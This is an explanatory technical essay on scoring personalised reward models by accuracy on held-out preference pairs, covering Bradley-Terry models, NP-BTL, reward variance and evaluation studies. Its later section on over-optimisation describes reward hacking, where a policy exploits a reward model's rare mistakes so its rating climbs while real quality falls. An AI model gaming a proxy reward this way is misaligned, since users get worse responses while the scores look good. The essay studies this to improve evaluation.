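# Testing a context-conditioned reward model on held-out preference pairs: what the accuracy measures and how many pairs it needs

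## Context pairs, target pairs and how a reward model is scored on them

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers of language models build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or well-put answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in a book of the same name. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's choices between responses and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they have the language model write new responses, rate these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce responses that earn high ratings. The reward stands in for the judgment of people, who cannot read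 every response, and Lambert calls it "at best a proxy objective".

An ordinary reward model gives a response the same reward no matter who is asking. Some newer ones also take a few of one person's past choices as input and adjust their rewards accordingly. Developers test such a model by measuring how often it correctly predicts further choices by the same person. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, call this standard practice, but dispute that a good result shows that the reward is useful for steering a language model.

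### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the one a person chose. To get from labels to rewards, researchers mostly rely on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of responses a and b, then

P(a chosen over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

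The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose r(a) is 1.4 and r(b) is 0.3. The difference is 1.1 and sigmoid(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that people will choose a over b three times out of four. Equal rewards give 0.5. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 101.4 and 100.3 would also give 0.75. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt does not change any predicted choice. A reward of 1.4 therefore means nothing by itself. Zhao concludes that one should judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether choices it gives an 80 per cent probability occur about 80 per cent of the time) and the behaviour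 it produces downstream.

### One reward for people who disagree

The formula does not depend on who is choosing. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, give a simple example of the problem this causes. One user prefers a formal response to a casual one, and another user prefers the casual one. A single reward fitted to both users' choices is nearly equal for the two responses, so it helps neither user.

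An uneven split causes a different problem. If 80 per cent of users choose a over b, the best-fitting difference in reward is about 1.39, because sigmoid(1.39) is 0.8. This difference describes the population correctly but puts the two responses in the wrong order for one user in five, and collecting more labels of the same kind will not fix that.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn at random, a single fitted Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses on the list. It does not take into account how much each person cares about the choice.

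Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students. Most of the students come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the trained chatbot mentions the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college. The students' income affects the labels, but the reward model isn't given it. The researchers call any missing information of this kind hidden context.

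### Context pairs

A conditional reward model recovers some of the hidden context from the person's own record. Besides the prompt and the response, its input includes a set C of preference pairs that the person has already labelled. These are the context pairs, and N_C is their number. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, with C added throughout:

P(a chosen over b, given C) = sigmoid(r(a | C) − r(b | C)).

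A casual response should get a higher reward when the context pairs come from someone who consistently chooses casual writing, and a lower one when they come from someone who avoids it. The person doesn't have to fill in a questionnaire or name the quality they prefer. N_C is usually small because the person must read and compare two responses for every label, as *PerSPL* (2026) points out.

Reward models differ in how they use the context pairs. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that receive the pairs as text in the prompt, models that compress them into a vector, and models whose parameters change to suit each user. The neural-process reward model in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) compresses the pairs into a vector. The model in *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes its parameters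 for each user, but only very few of them. It computes a user's reward as a weighted sum of several reward functions that all users share, of which one might favour conciseness and another formality. The context pairs adjust only that user's weights, starting from values that already suit a typical user fairly well.

### Target pairs, and why to hold them out

The same test applies to all these designs. It uses a second set of N_T pairs labelled by the same person, called the target pairs. The model receives the prompts and responses and has to predict the labels. One user's context pairs and target pairs together make up a task. Cai and colleagues and Rezk and colleagues both call the context pairs the "support set" and the target pairs the "query set", terms from meta-learning, the study of models that adapt to a new task from a few examples.

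Cai and colleagues keep the context pairs and target pairs disjoint, so that a model cannot do well merely by overfitting, that is, by matching the peculiarities of the little feedback a user has given. A program that looked up each pair in C and returned the stored label would be right on every context pair, but it would have no label to return for a new pair.

Some papers include the context set in the target set. In *Conditional Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018) trained networks to reconstruct a function from a few observed points, and they included those points among the targets. Kobalczyk and colleagues do the same with preference pairs. Each task has 20 target pairs, and the context pairs are a subset of them. When they evaluate the model, they report accuracy only on target pairs that were not in the context, so if ten of the 20 are context pairs, ten remain.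 Scored pairs are the target pairs that count towards the result, and n is their number per user. If the context and target sets are disjoint, n equals N_T.

A reward model can be tested on new pairs from users it was trained on, or on pairs from users left out of training. Developers train the shared part of the model to predict the target labels in tasks from many users. Kobalczyk and colleagues repeatedly pick a user at random, draw context and target pairs from that user's choices, and adjust the model to raise the probability of the target labels. A good score on new pairs from these same users does not show how well the model would do with a new user. Rezk and colleagues keep a group of users out of this training, then adapt the model to each of them with some of their pairs and score it on the rest. Lee and colleagues report accuracy for seen and unseen users separately.

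### Accuracy and log loss

Target accuracy is the share of scored pairs on which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward:

accuracy = (number of scored pairs with r(chosen | C) > r(rejected | C)) / n.

Random guessing scores 50 per cent on average, and a tie counts as a miss. The same measure works for models with quite different internal structures. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), for example, treats a user's reward as a direction in the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts. A pair still counts as correct if the chosen response gets a higher reward than the rejected one, which here means that it lies further along the direction.

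With several users, the overall accuracy depends on how it is averaged. Rezk and colleagues define accuracy separately for each user, while the formula in Lee and colleagues pools all users' test pairs, which gives more weight to users who have labelled more pairs. For example, if a model gets 8 of 10 pairs right for one user and 1 of 2 for another, the mean of the two users' accuracies is 65 per cent and the pooled accuracy is 75 per cent.

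Accuracy depends on the order of the two rewards and ignores the distance between them. Log loss takes the distance into account. For each scored pair, take the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made, take its natural logarithm and reverse the sign. Then average:

log loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(chosen over rejected, given C).

A lower log loss is better. A model that gives every choice a probability of one half has a log loss of ln 2, about 0.69. A confident prediction adds almost nothing to the total if it is right and a great deal if it is wrong. Kobalczyk and colleagues use the same quantity, summed instead of averaged, as their training loss.

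### One user, worked through

Take a user who has labelled three context pairs, on boiling an egg, on mortgages and on the colour of the sky. Each pair offered a short answer and a long one, and she chose the short answer every time. Her five target pairs also offer a short and a long answer. She chooses the short one in four of them, but when the prompt concerns the side effects of a medicine she wants the long one. A conditional reward model that has picked up her taste for brevity might return these rewards:

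| Target pair | Reward of chosen response | Reward of rejected response | Probability given to her choice | Log loss on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train refund | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Wine stain | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Inflation | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Side effects | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Thank-you note | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The chosen response has the higher reward in four pairs out of five, so the target accuracy is 80 per cent. The last column averages 0.42.

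Now take a second model that returns the same rewards except in one place: it gives the short answer about side effects 3.4 instead of 0.9. The difference on that pair falls from −0.5 to −3.0, the probability of her actual choice drops to 0.05, and the pair alone contributes 3.05. The second model still gets four pairs out of five right. Its log loss, though, is 0.83, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have had by giving every choice a probability of one half. Both models took three choices as evidence of a taste for brevity, and the second applied it much too confidently to a case where it did not hold. (Five pairs are far too few to make either figure reliable. They keep the arithmetic short.)

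### How a reward steers a language model

The policy is the language model whose output the developer wants to steer. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model rates them, and training changes the policy to make highly rated responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting policy. Zhao derives the ideal outcome, in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where r is the reward model's rating and β is the strength of the penalty.

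Other methods apply the reward at generation time, without changing the policy. Best-of-N sampling draws N complete responses and returns the one with the highest reward. At each step of generation, reward-guided decoding takes the most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a multiple of the reward to the log-probability of each, and keeps the token with the highest total. Rezk and colleagues concentrate on reward-guided decoding because they consider reinforcement learning for every user computationally infeasible at scale and best-of-N too slow for personalised text.

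The size of a reward difference matters more to some of these methods than to others. Suppose the two answers about side effects are the only possible responses and the policy starts out equally likely to give either. Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so with both answers as candidates it returns the unwanted short one under either of the two models above. After reinforcement learning with β set to 1, the policy would, in the ideal case, give the short answer 62 per cent of the time under the first model and 95 per cent under the second.

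## The case for judging a reward model by its accuracy on target pairs

Once a new user has labelled a few context pairs, Kobalczyk and colleagues want to predict which of any two new responses the user would prefer, and to have a language model write responses the user would choose. Target accuracy measures only the predictions. People who build conditional reward models have good reasons to treat it as the proper test of the reward model itself.

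### What the score has in its favour

A user's choices are the most direct evidence of her reward function, because nobody can observe a reward and she cannot report hers as a number. A model that has inferred the function from her old choices should be able to predict her new ones. On this view, the reward model's task is to predict new choices from a few old ones.

Suppose a policy draws two responses to each prompt and returns the one with the higher reward (best-of-N sampling with N = 2). If each target pair also consists of two responses drawn from that policy, target accuracy is the share of prompts on which the user receives the response she would have picked.

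Training and testing also use the same quantity. The developer trains the model to give a high probability to the labels of target pairs, given the context pairs, and then checks how well it predicts the labels of other target pairs. If it does well in training and badly in the test, either it has overfitted or the test users and pairs differ from the training ones. The developer need not wonder whether she optimised one thing and measured another. (The match is a little loose, because training minimises log loss while accuracy only counts correct orderings. Reporting log loss on the same pairs removes the discrepancy.)

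Testing on target pairs also takes less labelling, because a user's labels can be reused for every reward model. A test of generated text needs new judgments for each system, because each system writes different responses. It also mixes two sources of error. A user may dislike a personalised response because the reward model misjudged her taste, or because reinforcement learning failed to make the policy write good responses despite correct ratings from the reward model. Target accuracy doesn't involve a policy, so a low score suggests a problem with the reward model or inconsistent labels.

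The test also avoids circularity, because the reward model plays no part in writing the responses in the target pairs or in labelling them. A circular test would be to train a policy to earn high rewards and then check whether the reward model scores the trained policy's responses higher. A developer could expect that result even if the reward had nothing to do with anyone's taste.

### From missing pixels to missing choices

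The division into context and target sets comes from Garnelo and colleagues' work on reconstructing functions from a few observed points. In their image completion example, an image is a function that gives the brightness at each pixel position. Their network received some pixels of a handwritten digit and had to predict the brightness of every pixel. Given a single black pixel from the edge, which carries no information about the digit, it predicted the average of all the digits in the data. With more pixels, its prediction came closer to the particular digit.

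The network's encoder turns each observed point into a vector, the network averages these vectors, and a decoder combines the average with a new position to predict the value there. Because of the averaging, the network can take any number of observed points in any order. Garnelo and colleagues varied the number of points during training, so the network learned how uncertain its predictions should be when it has little information.

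Garnelo and colleagues called the two sets observations and targets. *Neural Processes* (2018) uses the terms "context points" and "target points". *Wasserstein Neural Processes* (2019) described including the context points among the targets as common practice. Predicting the context points is still not trivial, because the decoder gets all its information about them through one vector of fixed size. Even with every pixel of a digit as input, Garnelo and colleagues' network did not reproduce the image perfectly.

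The same paper also gives the basic reason for scoring on held-out points. The aim is to approximate the function everywhere, but a researcher can check only finitely many points, so she checks some whose values the model has not received.

Kobalczyk and colleagues apply this to preferences by treating each user's reward function as one draw from a population of functions. A pair of responses replaces the pixel position, and the user's choice between them replaces the brightness. The analogy is imperfect because brightness is a value of the function being estimated, while a choice shows only which of two values is higher.

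### How NP-BTL predicts a choice

They call their model NP-BTL, for neural process and Bradley-Terry-Luce (a longer name for the Bradley-Terry model). Its encoder summarises the context pairs in a vector z:

z = h₂( (1/N_C) × Σ h₁(chosen response, rejected response) ).

Here h₁ and h₂ are small neural networks, and the sum runs over the context pairs. For each pair, h₁ takes the chosen response followed by the rejected one, so the order encodes the label. The model averages the outputs of h₁, and h₂ maps the average to z.

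In the text experiments, the language model Llama-3-8B first converts each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, and its parameters stay fixed. The encoder reduces each context pair to a vector of 256 numbers. An attention layer then lets each pair's vector depend on the other pairs, and the model adds the vectors instead of averaging them. The final z also has 256 numbers, whether the user has labelled one pair or ten.

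The decoder g computes the reward of a response y from the response and z:

r(y | C) = g(y, z).

The reward model receives one response at a time, so it cannot predict a choice by comparing the two responses in a target pair. It has to place each response on a scale for this user. This supports judging the model by target accuracy, because a policy needs ratings of single responses and the test uses those same ratings.

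Each training task consists of 0 to 10 context pairs and 20 target pairs from one user. The model computes z from the context pairs and scores both responses in every target pair. The researchers then adjust the encoder and decoder together to lower the summed log loss on the target pairs, processing 64 tasks at once. For the text experiments, they stop after at most 450 adjustments and keep the version with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

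The encoder learns to extract a user's taste from the context pairs only because doing so improves predictions on the target pairs. The loss does not specify which kinds of user exist or what they care about. For a new user, the parameters stay fixed and the encoder processes her context pairs.

### Accuracy with more context pairs

Kobalczyk and colleagues first test the model on an artificial population whose true rewards they know. The "responses" are numbers y between 0 and 1, and there are two equally common kinds of user. Both kinds assign a reward of y when y is at most 0.5. Above 0.5, the first kind assigns 2y and the second assigns 1 − y. Offered 0.6 and 0.9, the first kind chooses 0.9 (rewards of 1.2 and 1.8) and the second chooses 0.6 (rewards of 0.4 and 0.1). An ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to everybody's choices is flat above 0.5, so it fits neither kind there.

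NP-BTL's accuracy on unseen pairs rises steadily with the number of context pairs:

| Context pairs | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy (%) | 75.2 | 80.0 | 88.2 | 93.6 | 97.2 |

With no context pairs, the model does about as well as an ordinary reward model, whose accuracy on these pairs is 75 per cent. With ten, its error rate falls from about one pair in four to one in 36. The same trained model produces all five figures, so the improvement can only come from the context pairs. This is a very clean demonstration, but the setting is easy because the simulated users never contradict themselves and the model only has to distinguish two kinds of user.

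The next experiment uses real text from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts and language-model responses scored for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The researchers simulate one kind of user who always chooses the more helpful response and another who always chooses the more honest one. They keep only pairs on which the two kinds disagree, which leaves 28,763 pairs for training and 3,509 for testing. NP-BTL receives the responses and the choices but not the scores.

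An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of user averages 50 per cent accuracy on these pairs, because any answer that suits one kind is wrong for the other. Kobalczyk and colleagues also train one reward model on helpfulness choices alone and another on honesty choices alone. These two models have an unfair advantage because their users are already sorted, and the researchers treat the models' accuracy as the upper limit. With ten context pairs, NP-BTL nearly matches both. It does so by separating the users in its vectors z, which form two clusters, one for each kind of user, as the number of context pairs grows.

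The result also holds when users are more varied. When the researchers add a third kind of user, who always chooses the more truthful response, NP-BTL again matches separately trained models given ten context pairs, although the clusters for honesty and truthfulness overlap more. In another version, each user weighs helpfulness and honesty differently, so there are no distinct kinds of user to identify. Accuracy still improves with more context pairs across the whole range of weightings.

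Kobalczyk and colleagues also apply this test to a policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Comparing a response's probability under the trained policy with its probability under the starting policy gives an implicit reward for that response. Kobalczyk and colleagues build a version of DPO whose policy depends on the context pairs, and the accuracy of its implicit reward also rises as the context grows. Researchers can therefore compare a reward model and a policy on the same pairs without asking anyone to read new text.

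### Later models and the same test

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, kept this way of testing but changed the model to a language model that takes the context pairs as text and returns a utility and a confidence score for each response. The difference in utility gives the usual Bradley-Terry probability μ that the user chooses one response over the other, and the two confidence scores determine a second quantity, τ. Together, μ and τ define a Beta distribution over the possible values of that probability. Its mean is μ, and it narrows as τ grows, so the model can output both a best guess and a measure of how firmly the context supports it.

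They call the method variational in-context reward modelling. The loss for a target pair has two parts:

loss = −E[ln p] + (λ/N_C) × KL(Beta distribution ‖ uniform distribution),

where p is the probability of the choice the person made and E is the average over the Beta distribution. The first part rewards confidence in the correct label. The second is a penalty, of strength λ, for moving away from the uniform distribution, which treats every value of p as equally plausible. The penalty weakens as N_C grows, so the model may become more confident with more context. The researchers prove that, for a single target pair, the loss is lowest at

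μ = (1 + N_C/λ) / (2 + N_C/λ).

With λ = 0.1, this gives a probability of 0.92 for one context pair and 0.994 for 16. Training never pushes the probability to 1, whereas ordinary Bradley-Terry training tends to.

On RM-Bench, a set of preference pairs about chat, safety, code and maths, Hong and colleagues draw the context pairs and the target pairs from the same subject area. Average accuracy rises from 60.5 per cent with one context pair to 67.6 with eight and 70.8 with 64. The model clearly benefits from the context. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model scores 70.2 without any, so 64 examples have mainly brought the new model level with an old one. (The standard deviation over four runs is 1.0 point.)

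Their test with reversed labels is a better argument for conditional models. The researchers take pairs about safety and helpfulness and swap every label in both the context and the targets, so the "chosen" response may be the harmful or dishonest one. A fixed reward model that scores 90 per cent on the original labels must score 10 per cent on the reversed ones. The conditional model scores up to 89 per cent on the reversed labels, which it could hardly do without using the context.

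Hong and colleagues also test the reward by using it to train a policy with reinforcement learning, on maths problems whose answers a program can verify. The context consists of eight pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to some other problem. The trained policy solves 53.8 per cent of MATH500 problems, compared with 51.4 per cent when trained with the ordinary reward model and 50.4 per cent when trained with a program that checks the final answer. But with λ at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the conditional model's figure drops to 50.2 per cent. A lead of two or three points is also small for what seem to be single training runs.

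On the maths pairs in RM-Bench, the ordinary reward model was more accurate than the conditional model with eight context pairs, scoring 62.1 per cent against 58.5, but the conditional model produced the better policy. This may be partly because Hong and colleagues multiplied the utility by a function of the confidence to get the training reward, so the policy did not learn from quite the same number that ranked the pairs.

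In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) use the test to train the policy itself. The language model receives some of a user's labelled pairs in its prompt, and its training loss depends on how well its implicit reward predicts the label of a held-out pair from the same user. Unlike Kobalczyk and colleagues, they keep context and target pairs separate even during training. They also point out that N binary choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so three context pairs can distinguish at most eight and ten pairs at most 1,024.

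The main results in *FSPO*, though, are win rates rather than target accuracies. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the personalised response to another system's response. The average is 87 per cent for simulated users, with a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues also asked 25 people to label some pairs and then compare responses to 11 new questions. The participants preferred the personalised response in 71 per cent of comparisons with the starting model.

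A win rate is closer to what users care about, but it is harder to interpret. In the largest simulation, with 1,500 users, FSPO wins 82.6 per cent of comparisons with the starting model. A model trained with the same type of loss, but apparently without any context pairs, wins 72.4 per cent. Most of the improvement over the starting model therefore seems to have little to do with the individual user. Target accuracy on pairs on which users disagree would isolate the effect of personalization, as the ordinary reward model's 50 per cent score on UltraFeedback shows.

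### The assumption about future choices

All these arguments assume that users' future choices will resemble those in the target pairs. They may not, for instance because the users may differ. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, also judge their models by accuracy on new pairs, but they test once with users like those in training and once with users of a new kind. In a simulation, the small language model GPT-2 gets 92.5 per cent of pairs right for familiar users and 69.4 per cent for the new kind, so testing only familiar users would have greatly overestimated its accuracy for the new ones.

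Sun and colleagues prove that a simpler model, with one layer of linear attention, can give new users the wrong probabilities even with unlimited context pairs. The model averages a user's choices and converts the average into predictions with a fixed linear rule learned from the training users. The average does not vary linearly with the strength of the user's preferences, so a rule that suits the training users can fail for others. The proof does not cover NP-BTL, whose encoder and decoder are nonlinear, but GPT-2 is also nonlinear and had the same problem in the simulation.

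Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times carry information about strength that the labels lack. Adding response times raises GPT-2's accuracy for the new kind of user to 87.5 per cent. They found a similar but smaller effect in records of 42 people choosing between foods. With 16 context pairs, response times raised accuracy for an unfamiliar group from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent.

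Sun and colleagues note that people's judgments shift as they gain experience or take on new goals, so even for a familiar user, labels collected last year won't reflect later changes. The labels may also be more clear-cut than real choices. Singh and colleagues use a language model to label pairs for their simulated users, and they discard any pair whose label changes when the two responses swap places. Real users will face many close calls like the ones they removed.

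The responses can differ as well. In the best-of-two example, target accuracy reflected the user's experience because the policy wrote the responses in each pair. NP-BTL's target pairs instead come from the same UltraFeedback collection as its training pairs. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to earn high rewards may write responses unlike any in that collection, and the target pairs do not test how the reward model rates them.

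## The case that accuracy is a weak guide to a reward's usefulness

Researchers first doubted the value of accuracy in work on ordinary reward models, which developers test on held-out preference pairs from many people. Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, but accuracy measures only the order.

Accuracy is a good guide to a reward model's usefulness only if the more accurate of two models usually produces the better policy, and that depends a great deal on how the developer uses the reward.

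### Reward variance

Reinforcement learning makes a response more probable if its reward is above the average for that prompt, and less probable if it is below. When all the responses the policy is likely to write get almost the same reward, the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model has put them in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, capture this with a quantity called reward variance. For one prompt, draw a response y from the policy, and let m be the average reward of such responses. Then

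reward variance = E[(r(y) − m)²],

where E is the average over the policy's responses. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independently drawn responses. Accuracy uses only the sign of that difference.

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by 100, so researchers have to put two reward models on a common scale before comparing them. That does not make the variances equal, though. Suppose a policy can write four responses to a prompt, of which people like A best and D least, and two reward models rate them as follows:

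| Response | Probability under the policy | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.333 | −0.4 | 0.96 |
| D | 0.001 | −1.0 | −1.00 |

Both rewards run from −1 to 1 and order every pair correctly, so both have 100 per cent accuracy. But the first has a variance of 0.33 and the second has a variance of 0.004, because the second uses nearly its whole range to separate D from the other responses, and the policy almost never produces D.

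A simple policy illustrates the effect on training. It has one adjustable number for each response, and a higher number makes that response more probable. The first training step raises A's number in proportion to A's probability times the difference between A's reward and the average reward. That product is 0.23 under the first reward and 0.007 under the second, so the second reward raises A's number by about 32 times less.

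Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by any fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3).

The bound applies to the true reward (what people want) as well as the reward model's own. In the example, V is 78 times smaller for the second reward, so the minimum time is about four times longer. Low variance makes the push weak at the start and also limits how fast it can change. The proof needs both facts, because a push that started weak but grew quickly could still raise the reward in a short time.

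Razin and colleagues prove two further results for policies with one adjustable number per response. First, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward under which learning takes arbitrarily long, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it is fast. The inaccurate reward gives a high value to one good response and orders the rest wrongly, which does little harm if the policy already writes the good response fairly often. Second, the better of two reward models for one policy can be the worse one for another, because the two policies write different responses.

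None of this makes accuracy undesirable. At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards lead to fast learning and others to slow learning. Best-of-N sampling isn't affected, since it uses only the order of the rewards, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. The theory assumes exact calculations and infinitely small training steps, so it needs testing on real language models.

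### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues ran their main test on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Judgments from people would have cost too much, so they took an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and let it label all the preference pairs. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs. Some pairs contained responses written by the policy itself, and the others came from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward was the true reward with the gaps between responses squeezed and the order unchanged, so it was perfectly accurate by construction. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured the following:

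| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

They trained the policy on each reward for six passes through the prompts, in three separate runs, and tracked the true reward of its responses. The true reward rose much more slowly under the squeezed reward than under less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training on a learned reward model could even raise the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, whose variance is fairly low. This advantage does not last, because with enough training on a learned reward, the true reward levels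 off earlier and may fall.

After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, including the squeezed reward, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. They acknowledge that including it partly explains the negative correlations, and that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with the gain.

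For the other five models, either variance or accuracy on the policy's own responses could explain the differences in learning, because the two fall together down the table. Accuracy on UltraFeedback mostly rises as they fall. The model trained only on UltraFeedback has the highest accuracy on that dataset but the lowest accuracy on the policy's responses and the lowest variance, so a developer choosing among the five by accuracy on UltraFeedback would have picked the model with the lowest variance.

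A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, as the theory predicts. RM-Gemma-2B's rewards had the highest variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most in training. But its accuracy was low, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. High variance speeds up the policy's learning but does not ensure that it learns the right behavior.

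### Ten reward models, each in turn the true one

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, directly measured how well accuracy predicts the quality of the policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same preference pairs, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They arranged the flips so that the training labels with 5 per cent flipped and those with 15 per cent flipped differed on 10 per cent of the pairs.

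They then treated one of the ten models as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. A copy's accuracy was the share of pairs in RewardBench, a widely used test set, that it put in the same order as the true reward. They repeated this with each model as the true reward, which gave 90 combinations of a true reward and a copy without needing human judges.

For the policy, they used the reward in two ways. One was best-of-N sampling with N = 1,280, applied to 2,733 prompts. The other was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without any penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They scored the outcome as the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved:

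share of gain = (J(copy) − J(start)) / (J(true) − J(start)).

J is the average true reward of the responses from one of three policies, which are the policy optimised on the copy, the starting policy and the policy optimised on the true reward. A value of 1 means that optimising on the copy worked as well as optimising on the true reward, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse than the starting policy.

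The Spearman correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. (Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated.) Accuracy therefore helps predict the share, more so for best-of-N, but copies with similar accuracy often led to very different shares of the gain.

Wen and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer picks the most accurate copy. They ranked the policies that the copies produced, took the reciprocal of the rank of the chosen copy's policy (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) and averaged over the choices of true reward. The average was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.5 for a copy whose policy always came second.

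The PPO correlation of 0.61 is less certain than it looks. In an appendix on the drift penalty, the same comparison without a penalty has a Spearman correlation of 0.48, and Wen and colleagues don't explain the difference. With a moderate penalty the correlation rises to 0.67, perhaps because the policy stays closer to where it started. The 90 combinations also aren't independent, since they come from only ten reward models and ten policies for each method.

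Random label flips are also a narrow kind of fault. Real reward models differ in training data and size as well. In supplementary best-of-N tests, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy correlated much more weakly with outcome among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among models of different sizes trained on the same data. They also used public reward models to choose among 32 responses and had GPT-4o judge the chosen ones. More accurate reward models tended to do better, but results again differed noticeably between models of similar accuracy.

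### Over-optimisation

A policy can earn higher and higher rewards from a reward model while its responses improve little or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking if the policy exploits a specific mistake in the reward. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Wen and colleagues worked out how much over-optimisation to expect at a given accuracy in the simplest case. Suppose the reward model's rating is the true reward plus independent noise:

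r = r_true + z.

Let the true reward follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the noise one with standard deviation σ. Responses selected for a high r have, on average, both a high true reward and lucky noise. If their average r is c, their average true reward is only d × c, where

d = s² / (s² + σ²).

A value of d close to 1 means that nearly all the apparent gain is real. The accuracy depends on the same two standard deviations. Wen and colleagues express it as an integral and solve it numerically, but for normal distributions the integral reduces to

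accuracy = 1 − (1/π) × arctan(σ/s),

with the arctangent in radians. Combining the two formulas gives d for any accuracy:

| Accuracy (%) | 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the apparent gain that is real (d) | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

If this described real reward models, a developer would need to know only the accuracy, since two models with the same accuracy would have the same d. The true reward would also never fall, but would rise more slowly than the rating.

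The results for best-of-N depart from the formula in both respects. Some combinations lie well away from the predicted curve. When Wen and colleagues used the model trained on unflipped labels as the true reward, the true reward hardly fell as best-of-N chose from more responses. When they instead used the model trained with 15 per cent of labels flipped, the true reward dropped noticeably for nearly all the copies, although some had about the same accuracy as in the first case. Independent normal noise cannot produce such a drop, so the reward models must also have another kind of error.

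An accurate reward model could still make a rare but severe mistake. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a feature, perhaps a particular phrase, that makes the reward model give a bad response its highest rating. Only 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain such a response, so the mistake lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Best-of-16 sampling would return a bad response for 1.6 per cent of prompts, and best-of-1,280 would do so for 72 per cent. Reinforcement learning can do the same damage by making such responses common.

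Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, observed this sort of reversal on programming problems with automatic tests. They used reward models to choose among up to 32 candidate programs. For many of the models, the chosen program became less likely to pass the tests once there were enough candidates.

### Whether calibration does better

Accuracy ignores the size of rewards, so the calibration check that Zhao recommends seems like a natural replacement. To compute the usual measure, expected calibration error, one groups the test pairs by the reward model's confidence, compares the average confidence in each group with the model's accuracy on that group, and averages the differences.

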